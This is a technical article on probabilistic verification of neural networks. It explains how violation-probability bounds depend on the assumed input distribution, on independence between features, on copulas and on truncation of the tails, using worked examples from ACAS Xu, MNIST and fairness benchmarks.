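# How probabilistic verification of neural networks depends on the assumed input distribution

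## What a probabilistic bound on a neural network assumes

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. In the common feedforward kind, each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every sum. This function is most often the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, but nobody can tell by reading thousands of them how the network will behave on an untested input. Neural network verification tries to prove how it will behave. Probabilistic verification, a part of this field, proves statements about how often a network misbehaves when its input varies at random.

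Someone must specify how the input varies before a probabilistic bound on a neural network can be derived, and the bound holds provided that this description is right.

### Unsafe region and input distribution

A trained network f maps an input x, a list of n numbers called features, to an output f(x). A *property* is a condition that f(x) should satisfy, usually a few linear inequalities. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that give aircraft steering advice to prevent collisions. Each network scores five possible steering advisories, and a typical property compares one score with the other four.

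The *unsafe region* U is the set of inputs on which the network violates the property. The weights and the property completely determine U, although nobody can write it down for a network of realistic size. The *input distribution* D is the probability distribution that the verifier assumes inputs follow. The *violation probability* is P(X ∈ U), where X is a random input drawn from D.

Many papers state the problem in terms of the probability that the output is safe. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, ask whether P(f(X) ∈ Y) ≥ η, where Y is the set of acceptable outputs and η is a threshold that the user picks. This is equivalent to asking whether the probability of a violation is at most 1 − η.

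D represents different things in different applications. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from a single image and let D describe random noise around it, such as noise from preprocessing or the environment. For Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, D can describe a population of people, which lets them test fairness by checking whether the network approves disadvantaged applicants at least, say, 0.8 times as often as advantaged ones. For ACAS Xu, D describes encounters between aircraft. Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, follow an earlier benchmark and give each input an independent normal distribution, centred on the middle of its permitted range, with a standard deviation of one sixth of the range's width. These distributions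 depend only on the ends of each range, so they are sensible for a benchmark but are not findings about air traffic.

### Yes or no, a bound, an estimate

The older kind of verification does not use D. A *worst-case (set-based) bound* is a guarantee for every input in a given set. The verifier proves that the set contains no point of U, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. This guarantee suits settings where an opponent picks the input. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) argues that it can be too strict in other settings, because one bad input invalidates it, however unlikely that input is to occur.

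A *sound bound* on the violation probability is a number δ for which the verifier has a proof that P(X ∈ U) ≤ δ under the stated assumptions. The user gives up a guarantee for every input but often gains a lot in return. Weng and colleagues compared how large an image perturbation each approach could certify. Accepting a 0.01% chance of failure raised the certified size by as much as 78.9% on small networks and 32.8% on large ones. The networks were unchanged and the computation was nearly the same, and all of the improvement came from the assumptions about the noise.

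The remaining option is to estimate from samples: draw many inputs, run the network on each, and count the failures. This works for any network, since nobody has to look inside it. The price is a small chance that the sample misleads. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, compute how many draws a user needs from a classical inequality:

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

ε is the largest error the user will tolerate in the estimated probability, and β is the chance that the error exceeds ε. For ε = 0.001 and 99.9% confidence (β = 0.001), the formula gives 3,800,452 samples. This number does not depend on the input dimension or the size of the network. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples, so estimating the probability of very rare failures this way requires a very large sample.

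Sampling also depends on the input distribution D, even though the formula does not contain it, because the samples have to be drawn from some distribution. Users of the *SAVER* software provide a sampling function or a simulator, and in one of its demonstrations the inputs follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The 99.9% confidence accounts for unlucky draws but not for a sampler that draws from the wrong distribution. A user with recordings from real operation could use those instead without specifying D, and the estimate would then apply to whatever process produced the recordings.

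### From linear bounds to a probability

Most sound methods rest on *linear bounds*, which are two linear functions of the input that enclose the network's output everywhere in a given input set. Let g(x) be a safety margin, positive when the property holds. The network would be linear on this set except for the relus whose input can take either sign, so the method replaces each of these with two straight lines, one below it and one above. Working back through the layers then gives linear functions L and M with L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ M(x) for every x in the set. A worst-case verifier checks that the smallest value of L over the set is positive. Weng and colleagues noticed that the same two functions also bound a probability. For a random input X, g(X) is positive whenever L(X) is, so P(g(X) > 0) is at least P(L(X) > 0). L(X) is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so its distribution is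 far easier to handle than the output's. If X is Gaussian, L(X) is too. These bounds hold only inside the chosen set, so the argument also requires X to lie in it.

A single pair of linear functions over a large set is usually too loose to be very useful, so verifiers commonly split the input space into boxes. Boetius and colleagues compute bounds on each box and classify it as proved safe, proved unsafe or undecided. They then split the undecided boxes and repeat the process. At any point, the total probability of the unsafe boxes is a sound lower bound on the violation probability, and one minus the total probability of the safe boxes is a sound upper bound. The gap between these bounds narrows as the undecided boxes shrink. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes the bounds in the same way, but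 first samples near the boundary of the unsafe region to find the splits that move the most probability out of the undecided boxes.

Both methods must compute the probability of a box, which restricts the input distributions they can handle. For Gaussian inputs, Li and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each feature falls in its own interval. This product is correct only if the features are independent, so for correlated Gaussian inputs they first change coordinates to remove the correlation. Boetius and colleagues accept a wider class of distributions, including mixtures and Bayesian networks, as long as the box probabilities have a closed form. The choice of D therefore depends partly on what is easy to compute, whether or not D describes the real inputs accurately.

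### The condition in front of the bound

Written out in full, the guarantee is a conditional statement:

If X follows D, then P(X ∈ U) ≤ δ.

The verifier computes the bound δ in two steps. It first proves that the set U of unsafe inputs lies inside V, the set of all inputs it has not managed to prove safe. This is a fact about the network's weights, so it holds whatever inputs arrive. The verifier then computes the probability that the input distribution D assigns to V and reports it as δ. The proof covers the network and the arithmetic, but the user supplies D, and no step of the proof tests it.

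The reported δ can be off for two reasons. First, V is usually larger than U, which makes δ too high. This error is always on the safe side, and more computation reduces it. Second, the assumed input distribution D may be wrong, which can make δ too high or too low, and more computation does not correct this. A very narrow interval therefore shows that the first error is negligible but is no evidence about the second, though readers can easily mistake a figure with five decimal places for such evidence.

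(There is a smaller gap too. Computers round, and Boetius and colleagues leave rounding errors out of their treatment while noting that a practical tool has to allow for them.)

People who build these methods know about the condition. Mangal and colleagues remark that a proof requires a known input distribution, that users will commonly not know theirs, and that they can still learn something useful about the network by using a standard distribution. They may well be right, but the resulting number applies to the standard distribution rather than the user's own. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), however, warn in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* that a single precise model can produce unreliable results when knowledge of the inputs is partial, and that assumptions about how features depend on one another often have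 no justification. They propose carrying a whole set of distributions through the network. They have not yet implemented this, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, so most practical work still starts from one distribution D.

### A network with two inputs

A very small network makes it possible to check all of this by hand. Goubault and Putot use one with two inputs, x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units,

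h1 = relu(x1 − x2) and h2 = relu(x1 + x2),

and two outputs, their difference y1 = h1 − h2 and their sum y2 = h1 + h2. The network is unsafe when y1 ≤ −2 and y2 ≥ 2.

In the unsafe region, y1 ≤ −2, so h2 ≥ h1 + 2. Since h1 cannot be negative, h2 is at least 2. The sum y2 is then at least 2, which makes the second condition redundant. It also follows that x1 + x2 is positive and equals h2. There are two cases.

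- If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and y1 = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = −2·x2. The output is unsafe exactly when x2 ≥ 1.
- If x1 < x2, then h1 = 0 and y1 = −(x1 + x2). The output is unsafe exactly when x1 + x2 ≥ 2, which also forces x2 above 1.

Together the cases give

U = { x2 ≥ 1 and x1 + x2 ≥ 2 }.

Within the permitted box, x2 never exceeds 1, so the unsafe region touches the box only along its upper edge, where x2 = 1 and x1 runs from 1 to 2. That contact is enough for a worst-case verifier to reject the box. If the unsafe condition were y1 < −2 instead of y1 ≤ −2, the unsafe region would miss the box altogether. Few real properties are this sensitive to whether the inequality is strict, but the sensitivity makes the example useful for showing what an answer depends on.

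Goubault and Putot first assume that both inputs are uniform and independent. The violating inputs lie on an edge, which has no area, so the violation probability is then exactly zero. Their finest computation gives an upper bound of 0.000003 on the probability that y1 ≤ −2. For the other condition, y2 ≥ 2, taken alone, they find a probability between 0.25 and 0.251 with uniform inputs, and between 0.066 and 0.067 with normal inputs over the same box. The network is the same and both intervals are narrow, but the probabilities differ by a factor of nearly four.

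For a reference answer, suppose that x1 is uniform on [−2, 2] and that x2 is the reading of an instrument. The underlying signal is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, independent of x1, and the instrument *clips* it: a signal above 1 shows as exactly 1, and a signal below −1 as exactly −1. The reading sits at the upper limit whenever the signal is two or more standard deviations above its mean, which has probability 0.0228. Given such a reading, the input is unsafe if x1 is at least 1, and this holds for a quarter of its range. So

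P(X ∈ U) = 0.0228 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0057, or about 0.57%.

A verifier that was not given U would compute upper bounds that approach this figure. Over the whole box, x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 both lie between −3 and 3, and on that range relu(z) is at least z/2 and at most (z + 3)/2. Using the lower bound for h1 and the upper bound for h2 gives y1 ≥ −x2 − 3/2, so the output can be unsafe only if x2 is at least 0.5. This already shows that most of the probability lies on safe inputs. Splitting the remaining region into smaller boxes and bounding the output on each shows that more of it does.

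| What the verifier shows | Inputs still not proved safe | Upper bound on P(X ∈ U) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bound over the whole box: y1 > −2 if x2 < 0.5 | x2 from 0.5 to 1 | 15.9% |
| If x1 < 1, then h2 < 2, so y1 > −2 | x1 from 1 to 2, x2 from 0.5 to 1 | 4.0% |
| If x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≤ 0.9, then y1 = −2·x2 ≥ −1.8 | x1 from 1 to 2, x2 above 0.9 | 0.90% |

Every figure in the last column is a sound bound, even the first, which is 28 times the true value of 0.57%. Further cuts just below x2 = 1 bring the bound arbitrarily close to the true value. The 3.8 million samples from the earlier calculation would give a comparable result, an estimate within 0.1 percentage points of the true value at 99.9% confidence.

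All of these numbers depend on the same assumed input distribution. The factor 0.25 comes from assuming that x1 is uniform over exactly [−2, 2]. The factor 0.0228 comes from assuming that the signal has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and that the normal curve is accurate two standard deviations out, where engineers typically have few measurements to check it against. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the signal and x1 are independent. If the signal tended to be high when x1 was large, the product would be too small. The edge has positive probability only because the instrument clips readings to its limits. If it discarded readings beyond those limits instead, the edge and the unsafe region would both have probability zero.

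## Independence of the input features

The 0.57% in the two-input example is the product of two probabilities: 0.0228 that the instrument reads its upper limit, and 0.25 that x1 is at least 1. Multiplying them is correct only if the inputs are *independent*, which means that the value of one carries no information about the value of the other. For n features the condition is

P(X1 ∈ B1, ..., Xn ∈ Bn) = P(X1 ∈ B1) × ... × P(Xn ∈ Bn)

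for every choice of sets B1 to Bn. Under independence the *marginals*, which are the distributions of the single features on their own, determine the whole input distribution. This makes the assumption very convenient, because an engineer can study one feature at a time and never has to ask how they vary together.

When a verifier splits the input space into small boxes, multiplying interval probabilities to get the probability of a box can be very inaccurate if the features are dependent. Suppose a box restricts each of five features to an interval of probability 0.1. If the features are independent, the box has probability 0.00001. If the five features always fall in their intervals together, it has probability 0.1, which is ten thousand times as much.

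Verifiers that use a linear bound L(x) = A1·x1 + ... + An·xn + d need the distribution of a weighted sum of the input features. If the features are independent, the probability density of the sum is the convolution of the densities of its terms, an integral over all the ways the terms can add up to a given total. Weng and colleagues describe this method for inputs with few features. For images, they use a concentration inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of many independent terms is far from its mean.

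### What independence buys

The step from linear bounds to a probability does not need independence. Weng and colleagues state it as the central theorem of PROVEN: if the linear functions L and M enclose the safety margin g whenever every feature lies within ε of its value in a given image x0, then for any random input X that stays in this box, and any threshold a,

P(L(X) > a) ≤ P(g(X) > a) ≤ P(M(X) > a).

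The features may depend on one another in any way in this step. Independence matters in the next step, which is to calculate P(L(X) > 0).

For this step the authors assume that the features are independent, that each stays within ε of its value in x0, and that each is distributed symmetrically around that value. Let μ = L(x0) be the value of the linear bound at the original image. Their corollary states that, for μ > 0,

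P(L(X) ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²)),

where ‖A‖₂ is the square root of A1² + ... + An². This is Hoeffding's inequality, and the standard proof is short enough to show where independence does its work. Let Wi = Ai·(Xi − x0i) be the amount by which feature i moves L, and let S be the sum of all the Wi. L(X) falls to zero or below only if S ≤ −μ, and by symmetry this is exactly as likely as S ≥ μ.

1. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives P(S ≥ μ) ≤ exp(−sμ) · E[exp(sS)], where E denotes the expected value.
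2. Because the Wi are independent, E[exp(sS)] is the product of the n factors E[exp(sWi)].
3. Each Wi has mean zero and lies between −|Ai|ε and |Ai|ε, so its factor is at most exp(s²Ai²ε²/2).
4. Multiplying the factors and choosing s = μ/(ε²‖A‖₂²), which makes the result as small as possible, gives the bound.

A worst-case verifier has to allow for every feature moving by ε in the most harmful direction at once, which lowers L by ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values |Ai|. The two kinds of guarantee therefore require different margins:

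- worst case: μ > ε‖A‖₁
- failure probability at most δ: μ ≥ ε‖A‖₂ · √(2 ln(1/δ))

A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 features. If all the coefficients equal the same positive number c, then ‖A‖₁ is 784c and ‖A‖₂ is 28c. For δ = 0.0001 the square root is 4.29, so the probabilistic guarantee requires a margin of 120cε, while the worst-case guarantee requires 784cε. At the same margin, the probabilistic guarantee holds for noise 6.5 times as large, because increases in some pixel values offset decreases in others.

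The gain therefore depends on having many features of similar weight. ‖A‖₁ is never more than √n times ‖A‖₂, so with 18 features or fewer the formula cannot improve on the worst-case margin at δ = 0.0001. This makes it useless for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs.

A strength of the corollary is that it depends only on the range and symmetry of the marginals, not on the rest of their shape. It covers both uniform noise and noise that moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down with equal probability. The difference between the two can matter a lot in practice. Weng and colleagues attacked 100 test images with up to 300,000 random perturbations of size 0.25. On one small network for handwritten digits, uniform noise eventually fooled the network on 25% of the images and full-ε noise on 72%. A user who is unsure which kind of noise to expect can apply the same bound to both, provided that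 the pixels are independent.

The measured gains are mostly well below 6.5. The table gives the largest perturbation that the 2019 version of PROVEN certified for selected networks. Pixel values range from −0.5 to 0.5. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, CIFAR and TinyImageNet contain small colour photographs, and arctan is a smooth alternative to relu.

| Network | Worst case | 99.99% confidence | Gain |
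|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, arctan | 0.0375 | 0.1311 | 3.5× |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 neurons, relu | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 1.8× |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons, relu | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 1.3× |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons, relu | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 1.1× |
| MNIST, residual network, relu | 0.0175 | 0.0183 | 1.0× |
| TinyImageNet, 7-layer convolutional, relu | 0.0725 | 0.0737 | 1.0× |

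Unequal coefficients explain part of the shortfall. The rest comes from the linear bounds, which become looser as the box grows. For the CIFAR network, for example, lowering the required confidence from 99.99% to 5% cuts the margin needed in the formula by a factor of 13, yet the certified size rises only from 0.00209 to 0.00210. At about that size, the linear lower bound evidently drops to zero even at the original image, so no assumption about the noise can increase the certified size further. Weng and colleagues likewise suspect that looser bounds are why deeper networks gain less.

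### When the noise is shared

Electronic noise is often close to independent across a camera's pixels, but a change in lighting shifts all the pixel values together.

Suppose that every pixel shifts by the same random amount T, uniform between −ε and ε. Each pixel's noise is still symmetric and within ε, as the corollary requires. With 784 equal coefficients, L now moves by 784cT. At a margin of 120cε, where the formula gives a failure probability of at most 0.01%, L drops to zero or below whenever T is less than −0.153ε, which happens 42% of the time. If g is itself linear on the box, 42% is the true failure rate. Otherwise the true rate may be lower, but the 0.01% bound is no longer proven. Reaching 0.01% under this shared shift would require 99.98% of the worst-case margin, so almost all of the gain over the worst-case analysis is lost.

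Weng and colleagues remark that their corollary extends to correlated noise if the sum of the Wi is symmetric. The shared shift is a counterexample, since its sum, 784cT, is symmetric and the bound still fails by a factor of more than 4,000. The extension fails because step 2 of the proof breaks down when the features are dependent. Symmetry doesn't fix this. It only lets the proof exchange the lower tail for the upper one, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to either tail without it. The corollary is still correct for independent noise.

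The inequality holds without independence if we treat the whole sum as a single bounded variable, but then ‖A‖₁ replaces ‖A‖₂. At δ = 0.0001 the required margin becomes 4.3 times the worst-case margin, so the bound is useless.

The paper also suggests that some forms of negative correlation may be manageable. This is more plausible, because mathematicians have proved similar inequalities for certain negatively dependent variables. However, the effect of dependence also depends on the signs of the coefficients. If X2 always moves opposite to X1 by the same amount, then X1 + X2 stays constant but X1 − X2 moves twice as far as X1 alone. Positive dependence can likewise be harmless. If half of the 784 coefficients were c and the other half −c, a uniform change in brightness would not change L, and the bound that assumes independence would be too conservative.

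A shift that moves all the pixels in lockstep is an extreme case, but very weak dependence is enough to do serious damage. Let the features be normal with equal variances σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is

nσ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For n = 784 and ρ = 0.01, the factor in brackets is 8.83, so the standard deviation is 2.97 times what it would be under independence. An event four standard deviations from the mean under independence is 1.35 standard deviations from the mean with this correlation.

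| Correlation between each pair | Probability of the "4-sigma" event |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003 |
| 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.01 is hard to detect by comparing two pixels. With N images, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 1/√N, so it would take some 40,000 images for the correlation to stand two standard errors above zero. It is much easier to detect in the average noise over all the pixels, because the variance of that average is almost nine times what independence predicts. A few dozen repeated images of the same scene would reveal the difference. A user of a linear bound can run the same check on L by computing it on recorded inputs and comparing its spread with the spread that independence predicts. This only tests the bulk of the distribution, and only for that particular weighted sum.

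### What the marginals leave open

Suppose an engineer knows every marginal exactly and nothing about the dependence. Copulas make it possible to say precisely what is missing. A *copula* is the joint cumulative distribution function of variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1. Sklar's theorem states that for every joint distribution function H of two features, with marginal distribution functions F1 and F2, there is a copula C such that

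H(x1, x2) = C(F1(x1), F2(x2)).

If the marginals are continuous, the joint distribution has only one copula C. F1(X1) is the percentile of X1 in its own distribution, so the copula describes how the features' percentiles are related, regardless of the features' units or the shapes of their distributions. Assuming independence means choosing C(u, v) = u·v from infinitely many possible copulas, and knowing the marginals is no reason to prefer it.

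The Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds limit every copula:

max(u + v − 1, 0) ≤ C(u, v) ≤ min(u, v).

The same limits hold for the joint probability of any two events. The upper limit is the probability of the rarer event, because the two cannot happen together more often than that event happens. If their probabilities add up to more than 1, the lower limit is the excess over 1, because the events must overlap by at least that much.

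In the two-input example with the clipped instrument, the two events have probabilities 0.0228 and 0.25, so without assuming independence the violation probability can be anything from 0 to 0.0228. The table adds two cases with a Gaussian copula, which links the inputs' percentiles like those of two correlated normal variables.

| Dependence between the signal and x1 | P(X ∈ U) |
|---|---|
| Signals above the limit occur only when x1 < 1 | 0 |
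| Gaussian copula, correlation −0.5 | 0.04% |
| Independent | 0.57% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | 1.6% |
| Signals above the limit occur only when x1 ≥ 1 | 2.3% |

The error from assuming independence is modest here, since the worst copula multiplies the answer by four. The bounds quickly become very wide as the number of features grows. If each of 784 pixels stays inside some interval with probability 0.99, then under independence the probability that they all do is 0.04%. Without independence, it can be anything from 0 to 99%.

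Goubault and Putot ran an analysis of this kind on the two-input network, with both inputs uniform and each marginal cut into 100 pieces. For the probability that y1 ≤ −2, they obtained the interval [0, 0.07] when they assumed independence and [0, 0.26] when they left the dependence open. The true probability is 0 under every copula, because inside the box y1 ≤ −2 requires x2 = 1, and a uniform x2 equals 1 with probability zero. The increase in width therefore does not reflect real uncertainty caused by the unknown dependence. The interval for y2 ≥ 2 grew from [0.05, 0.52] to [0, 1], although the true probability is again the same under every copula. It is 0.25, because inside the box the condition holds exactly when x1 ≥ 1.

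All of the widening in this example thus comes from loose analysis. With the clipped instrument, some of it would be real, up to the 2.3% in the table. An interval computed for unknown dependence generally includes both real uncertainty and looseness from the analysis, and its width alone does not show how much comes from each. Goubault and Putot report much narrower intervals for the same network, using a sharper method that they developed only for independent inputs.

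### Dependence that the network creates

The bound is loose because the coarser method keeps a separate distribution for each neuron and doesn't record how the neurons vary together. But x1 feeds into both hidden units, h1 = relu(x1 − x2) and h2 = relu(x1 + x2), so they are dependent even when the inputs are independent. With independent uniform inputs, the correlation between x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 is 0.6. Goubault and Putot therefore treat the dependence between h1 and h2 as unknown, which makes the bound less precise but keeps it sound.

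*Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses characteristic functions to carry the input distribution forward layer by layer. The characteristic function of a random variable X is φ(t) = E[exp(itX)], where i is the imaginary unit. It encodes the whole distribution and exists even for distributions that have no mean. The paper derives an exact formula for how relu changes the characteristic function of a single neuron. To obtain the distribution of the final weighted sum, it multiplies the characteristic functions of the neurons in the last hidden layer. This product is correct if those neurons are independent, but generally wrong otherwise. Wang and Tsiotras note that the method assumes the neurons in each layer are independent.

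The two-input network shows how large the error can be. With independent uniform inputs, h1 and h2 have the same marginal: each is zero with probability 1/2, has density 1/4 between 0 and 1, and has a density that falls steadily from 1/4 to zero between 1 and 3. Combining these two exact marginals as if h1 and h2 were independent gives

P(y1 ≤ −2) = P(h2 ≥ h1 + 2) = 1/32 + 1/192 ≈ 3.6%,

where the true probability is zero. The error can go the other way as well. The same calculation gives 19.8% for y2 ≥ 2, where the true probability is 25%. If y2 ≥ 2 were the unsafe condition, the result would be too optimistic, even though the input distribution was exactly right and every single-neuron calculation was exact.

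Pilipovsky and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, and compared the results with 10,000 samples per network. In one trial, presented as an example of close agreement, the discrepancy was 0.049. The experiment permitted a 0.05 probability of an unsafe output, so an error of this size could easily change the verdict. Numerical error in the transforms may account for part of the discrepancy.

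Linear bounds avoid this problem because they are functions of the inputs, and their coefficients reflect every path by which an input reaches the output. Verifiers that split the input space into boxes also avoid it, because they compute probabilities only for the inputs. With either approach, the user has to describe the dependence between the input features, and any dependence that arises inside the network follows from its weights.

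### Verifiers that accept dependent inputs

Normally distributed inputs don't have to be independent if their covariance matrix Σ is known. L(X) is then normal with variance AΣAᵀ, a case that Weng and colleagues treat alongside their Hoeffding bound. For 784 pixels, Σ has 307,720 distinct entries that must be estimated.

Even a perfect covariance matrix does not settle the matter when the inputs are not normal. Suppose that each pixel moves up or down by one unit. In 99% of images the pixels move independently, and in 1% a lighting fault moves them all in the same direction. Every pair of pixels then has correlation 0.01, the same as in the normal example above, and the sum has the same variance. The tails are quite different:

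| Sum exceeds its mean by | Normal, correlation 0.01 | Rare lighting fault |
|---|---|---|
| 4 independent standard deviations | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10 independent standard deviations | 0.04% | 0.5% |

The normal model is far too pessimistic at four standard deviations and too optimistic by a factor of 13 at ten. The second error is more worrying because verification is mostly about rare events.

Another remedy is the change of coordinates mentioned earlier, which expresses the dependent features as functions of independent ones. Boetius and colleagues do this for normal inputs with covariance Σ. They find a matrix B with BBᵀ = Σ and add a linear layer in front of the network that multiplies independent standard normal variables by B and adds the mean. The verifier then works on the extended network, whose inputs are independent.

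The idea also works for some inputs that are not normally distributed. For example, the noise in each pixel might consist of a brightness shift of at most 0.1ε, shared by all pixels, plus independent noise of at most 0.9ε. This model has 785 independent variables, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. With equal coefficients c, the shift contributes 78.4cε to the new version of ε‖A‖₂, and the independent noise contributes 25.2cε in total. The root of the sum of their squares is 82.4cε. Sharing a tenth of the noise therefore reduces the gain over the worst-case margin from 6.5 to 2.2, but the bound is still sound.

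In the Bayesian networks that Boetius and colleagues accept, the distribution of each feature depends on the values of a few others. These dependencies matter for their fairness tests. Suppose that a neural network does not take an applicant's sex as input and approves everyone who works at least 40 hours a week, and that 70% of men and 50% of women do so. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.71, which is below the usual threshold of 0.8. If the input distribution made sex independent of working hours, both groups would have the same approval rate and the ratio would be 1. If all features were independent, the test would certify as fair any neural network that does not use sex directly, even one that discriminates through related features.

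The benchmark from United States census data uses a Bayesian network, which can represent dependence between features, fitted to eight features including sex, age, education and weekly working hours. The verifier handled versions with up to seven features in less than half an hour each, but the version with all eight exceeded the one-hour limit. The ACAS Xu tests use a uniform distribution over a box, which implicitly assumes that the inputs are independent. The distances, angles and speeds in real encounters between aircraft are presumably related.

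Wang and Tsiotras's verifier requires even less of the input distribution. It splits the problem according to whether the input to a given ReLU is positive or negative, then computes the probability that several linear inequalities in X all hold. This is a standard calculation for normal inputs with any covariance matrix, and for other distributions the user can integrate the joint density or draw samples. The method therefore accepts dependent inputs, but the covariance matrices in their experiments are diagonal, so the published success rates are for normal noise with independent features. They also estimate the probabilities by sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems, so these results are not strictly sound bounds.

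## Cutting off the tails of the input distribution

A normal distribution gives some probability to every interval, however far it lies from the mean. But linear bounds enclose the network's output only on a bounded set of inputs, so anyone who assumes normal noise has to cut off its tails. The resulting violation probability depends on how they treat the probability in those tails.

The restriction comes from the relu, because no line az + b lies above relu(z) for every z. The slope a would have to be at least 1 to stay above relu(z) = z for large positive z, and at most 0 to stay above zero for large negative z. On a bounded interval from −r to r, the line (z + r)/2 is an upper bound, but it is r/2 too high at z = 0, so wider intervals give looser bounds.

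One can avoid cutting off the tails by splitting the input space according to the sign of each ReLU's input, as Wang and Tsiotras do. The network is exactly linear on any region where no ReLU's input changes sign, even if the region extends to infinity. But a large network has far too many such regions to go through them all, so verifiers commonly start from a bounded box.

### Truncation, clipping and no limit at all

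In the two-input example, x1 is uniform on [−2, 2], the signal behind x2 is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and an input is unsafe if x2 ≥ 1 and x1 + x2 ≥ 2. The violation probability depends on how the instrument treats signals beyond ±1:

| Treatment of signals beyond ±1 | P(X ∈ U) |
|---|---|
| Truncation: the instrument discards them and measures again | 0 |
| Clipping: the instrument shows the nearest limit | 0.57% |
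| No limit: the network receives the signal itself | 0.67% |

The last figure is new. For a signal s between 1 and 4, the input is unsafe if x1 ≥ 2 − s, which has probability s/4. Averaging this over signals above 1 gives 0.25 × 0.5 × φ(2) ≈ 0.0067, where φ(2) ≈ 0.054 is the height of the standard normal curve two standard deviations from its mean. Clipping gives a lower figure because it turns a signal of, say, 1.3 into a reading of 1, which is unsafe for fewer values of x1.

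Each answer is correct for a different instrument, and it is easy to compute one and report it as another. Goubault and Putot analysed the same network with normal inputs, and their finest computation puts the probability that y1 ≤ −2 between 0.00006 and 0.00011. If each standard deviation is one sixth of the input's range, as in their ACAS Xu tests, truncation gives exactly 0, clipping gives 0.00009 and unbounded inputs give 0.00012, so only the clipping value falls within their bounds. They call the normal distribution truncated, but their method evidently shortens the outermost intervals and keeps the full probability of each. The bounds are therefore sound for an instrument that clips, but too low for one with no limits.

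Clipping is also the easiest case for a verifier. Two relus are enough to express it:

clip(z) = relu(z + 1) − relu(z − 1) − 1

If the real system clips inputs to the analysed region before they reach the network, no probability remains outside that region. The verifier only has to add the probability in the tails to the boxes that touch the region's edge. Adding the clipping step to the model alone does not help, because the real network would still receive the extreme values.

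### Allowing for the excluded mass

Suppose that the system neither clips nor discards anything, and that the verifier has analysed only the inputs in a box B. The *excluded mass* is the probability that the input distribution gives to inputs outside B. Every unsafe input is either in B or outside it, so

P(X ∈ U) ≤ P(X ∈ U | X ∈ B) · P(X ∈ B) + P(X ∉ B).

The first term alone is a lower bound on P(X ∈ U). The true value can exceed it by as much as the excluded mass, which happens if the network misbehaves on every input outside B. A sound upper bound must therefore add all of the excluded mass to the first term, unless something is known about how the network behaves outside B.

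For the box in the example, the conditional probability is zero and the excluded mass is 2 × 0.0228, so the corrected bound is 4.6%, almost seven times the true value of 0.67%. A wider box reduces the excluded mass but loosens the linear bounds, as the table shows. The third column uses one linear bound over the whole box, and the last column assumes that the verifier computes the exact probability inside the box.

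| Range of x2 | Excluded mass | Corrected bound, one linear bound | Corrected bound, exact inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (2 standard deviations) | 4.6% | 18% | 4.6% |
| −1.5 to 1.5 (3 standard deviations) | 0.27% | 31% | 0.89% |
| −2 to 2 (4 standard deviations) | 0.006% | 50% | 0.68% |

With a single linear bound, widening the box makes the result worse. A verifier that splits the box can approach the values in the last column, where the corrected bound quickly converges to the true value. It needs no separate correction if it computes box probabilities from the original distribution rather than a rescaled one, because its upper bound then already counts everything outside the starting box as unsafe.

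### Three standard deviations in 784 dimensions

When Weng and colleagues apply PROVEN to independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, L(X) has standard deviation σ‖A‖₂. A failure probability of 0.01% therefore requires the margin μ = L(x0) to satisfy

μ ≥ 3.72σ‖A‖₂.

L is valid only within ε of the original image, so the authors limit σ to ε/3, which puts 99.7% of the density in that region. Their corollary for normal noise uses an approximation sign, whereas the one for bounded noise uses a proper inequality. L(X) is exactly normal, so the only approximation is using L outside the region where it is valid.

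The figure of 99.7% is correct for one pixel. For all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to stay within three standard deviations, the probability is

0.9973^784 ≈ 0.12.

In a typical noisy image, about two pixels lie outside the range. Cutting off the tails excludes 88% of the probability mass, so the sound version of a 99.99% certificate guarantees correct behaviour with a probability of only 12%. The paper also lists results for TinyImageNet, whose images have 12,288 features. The probability that all of them stay in range is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

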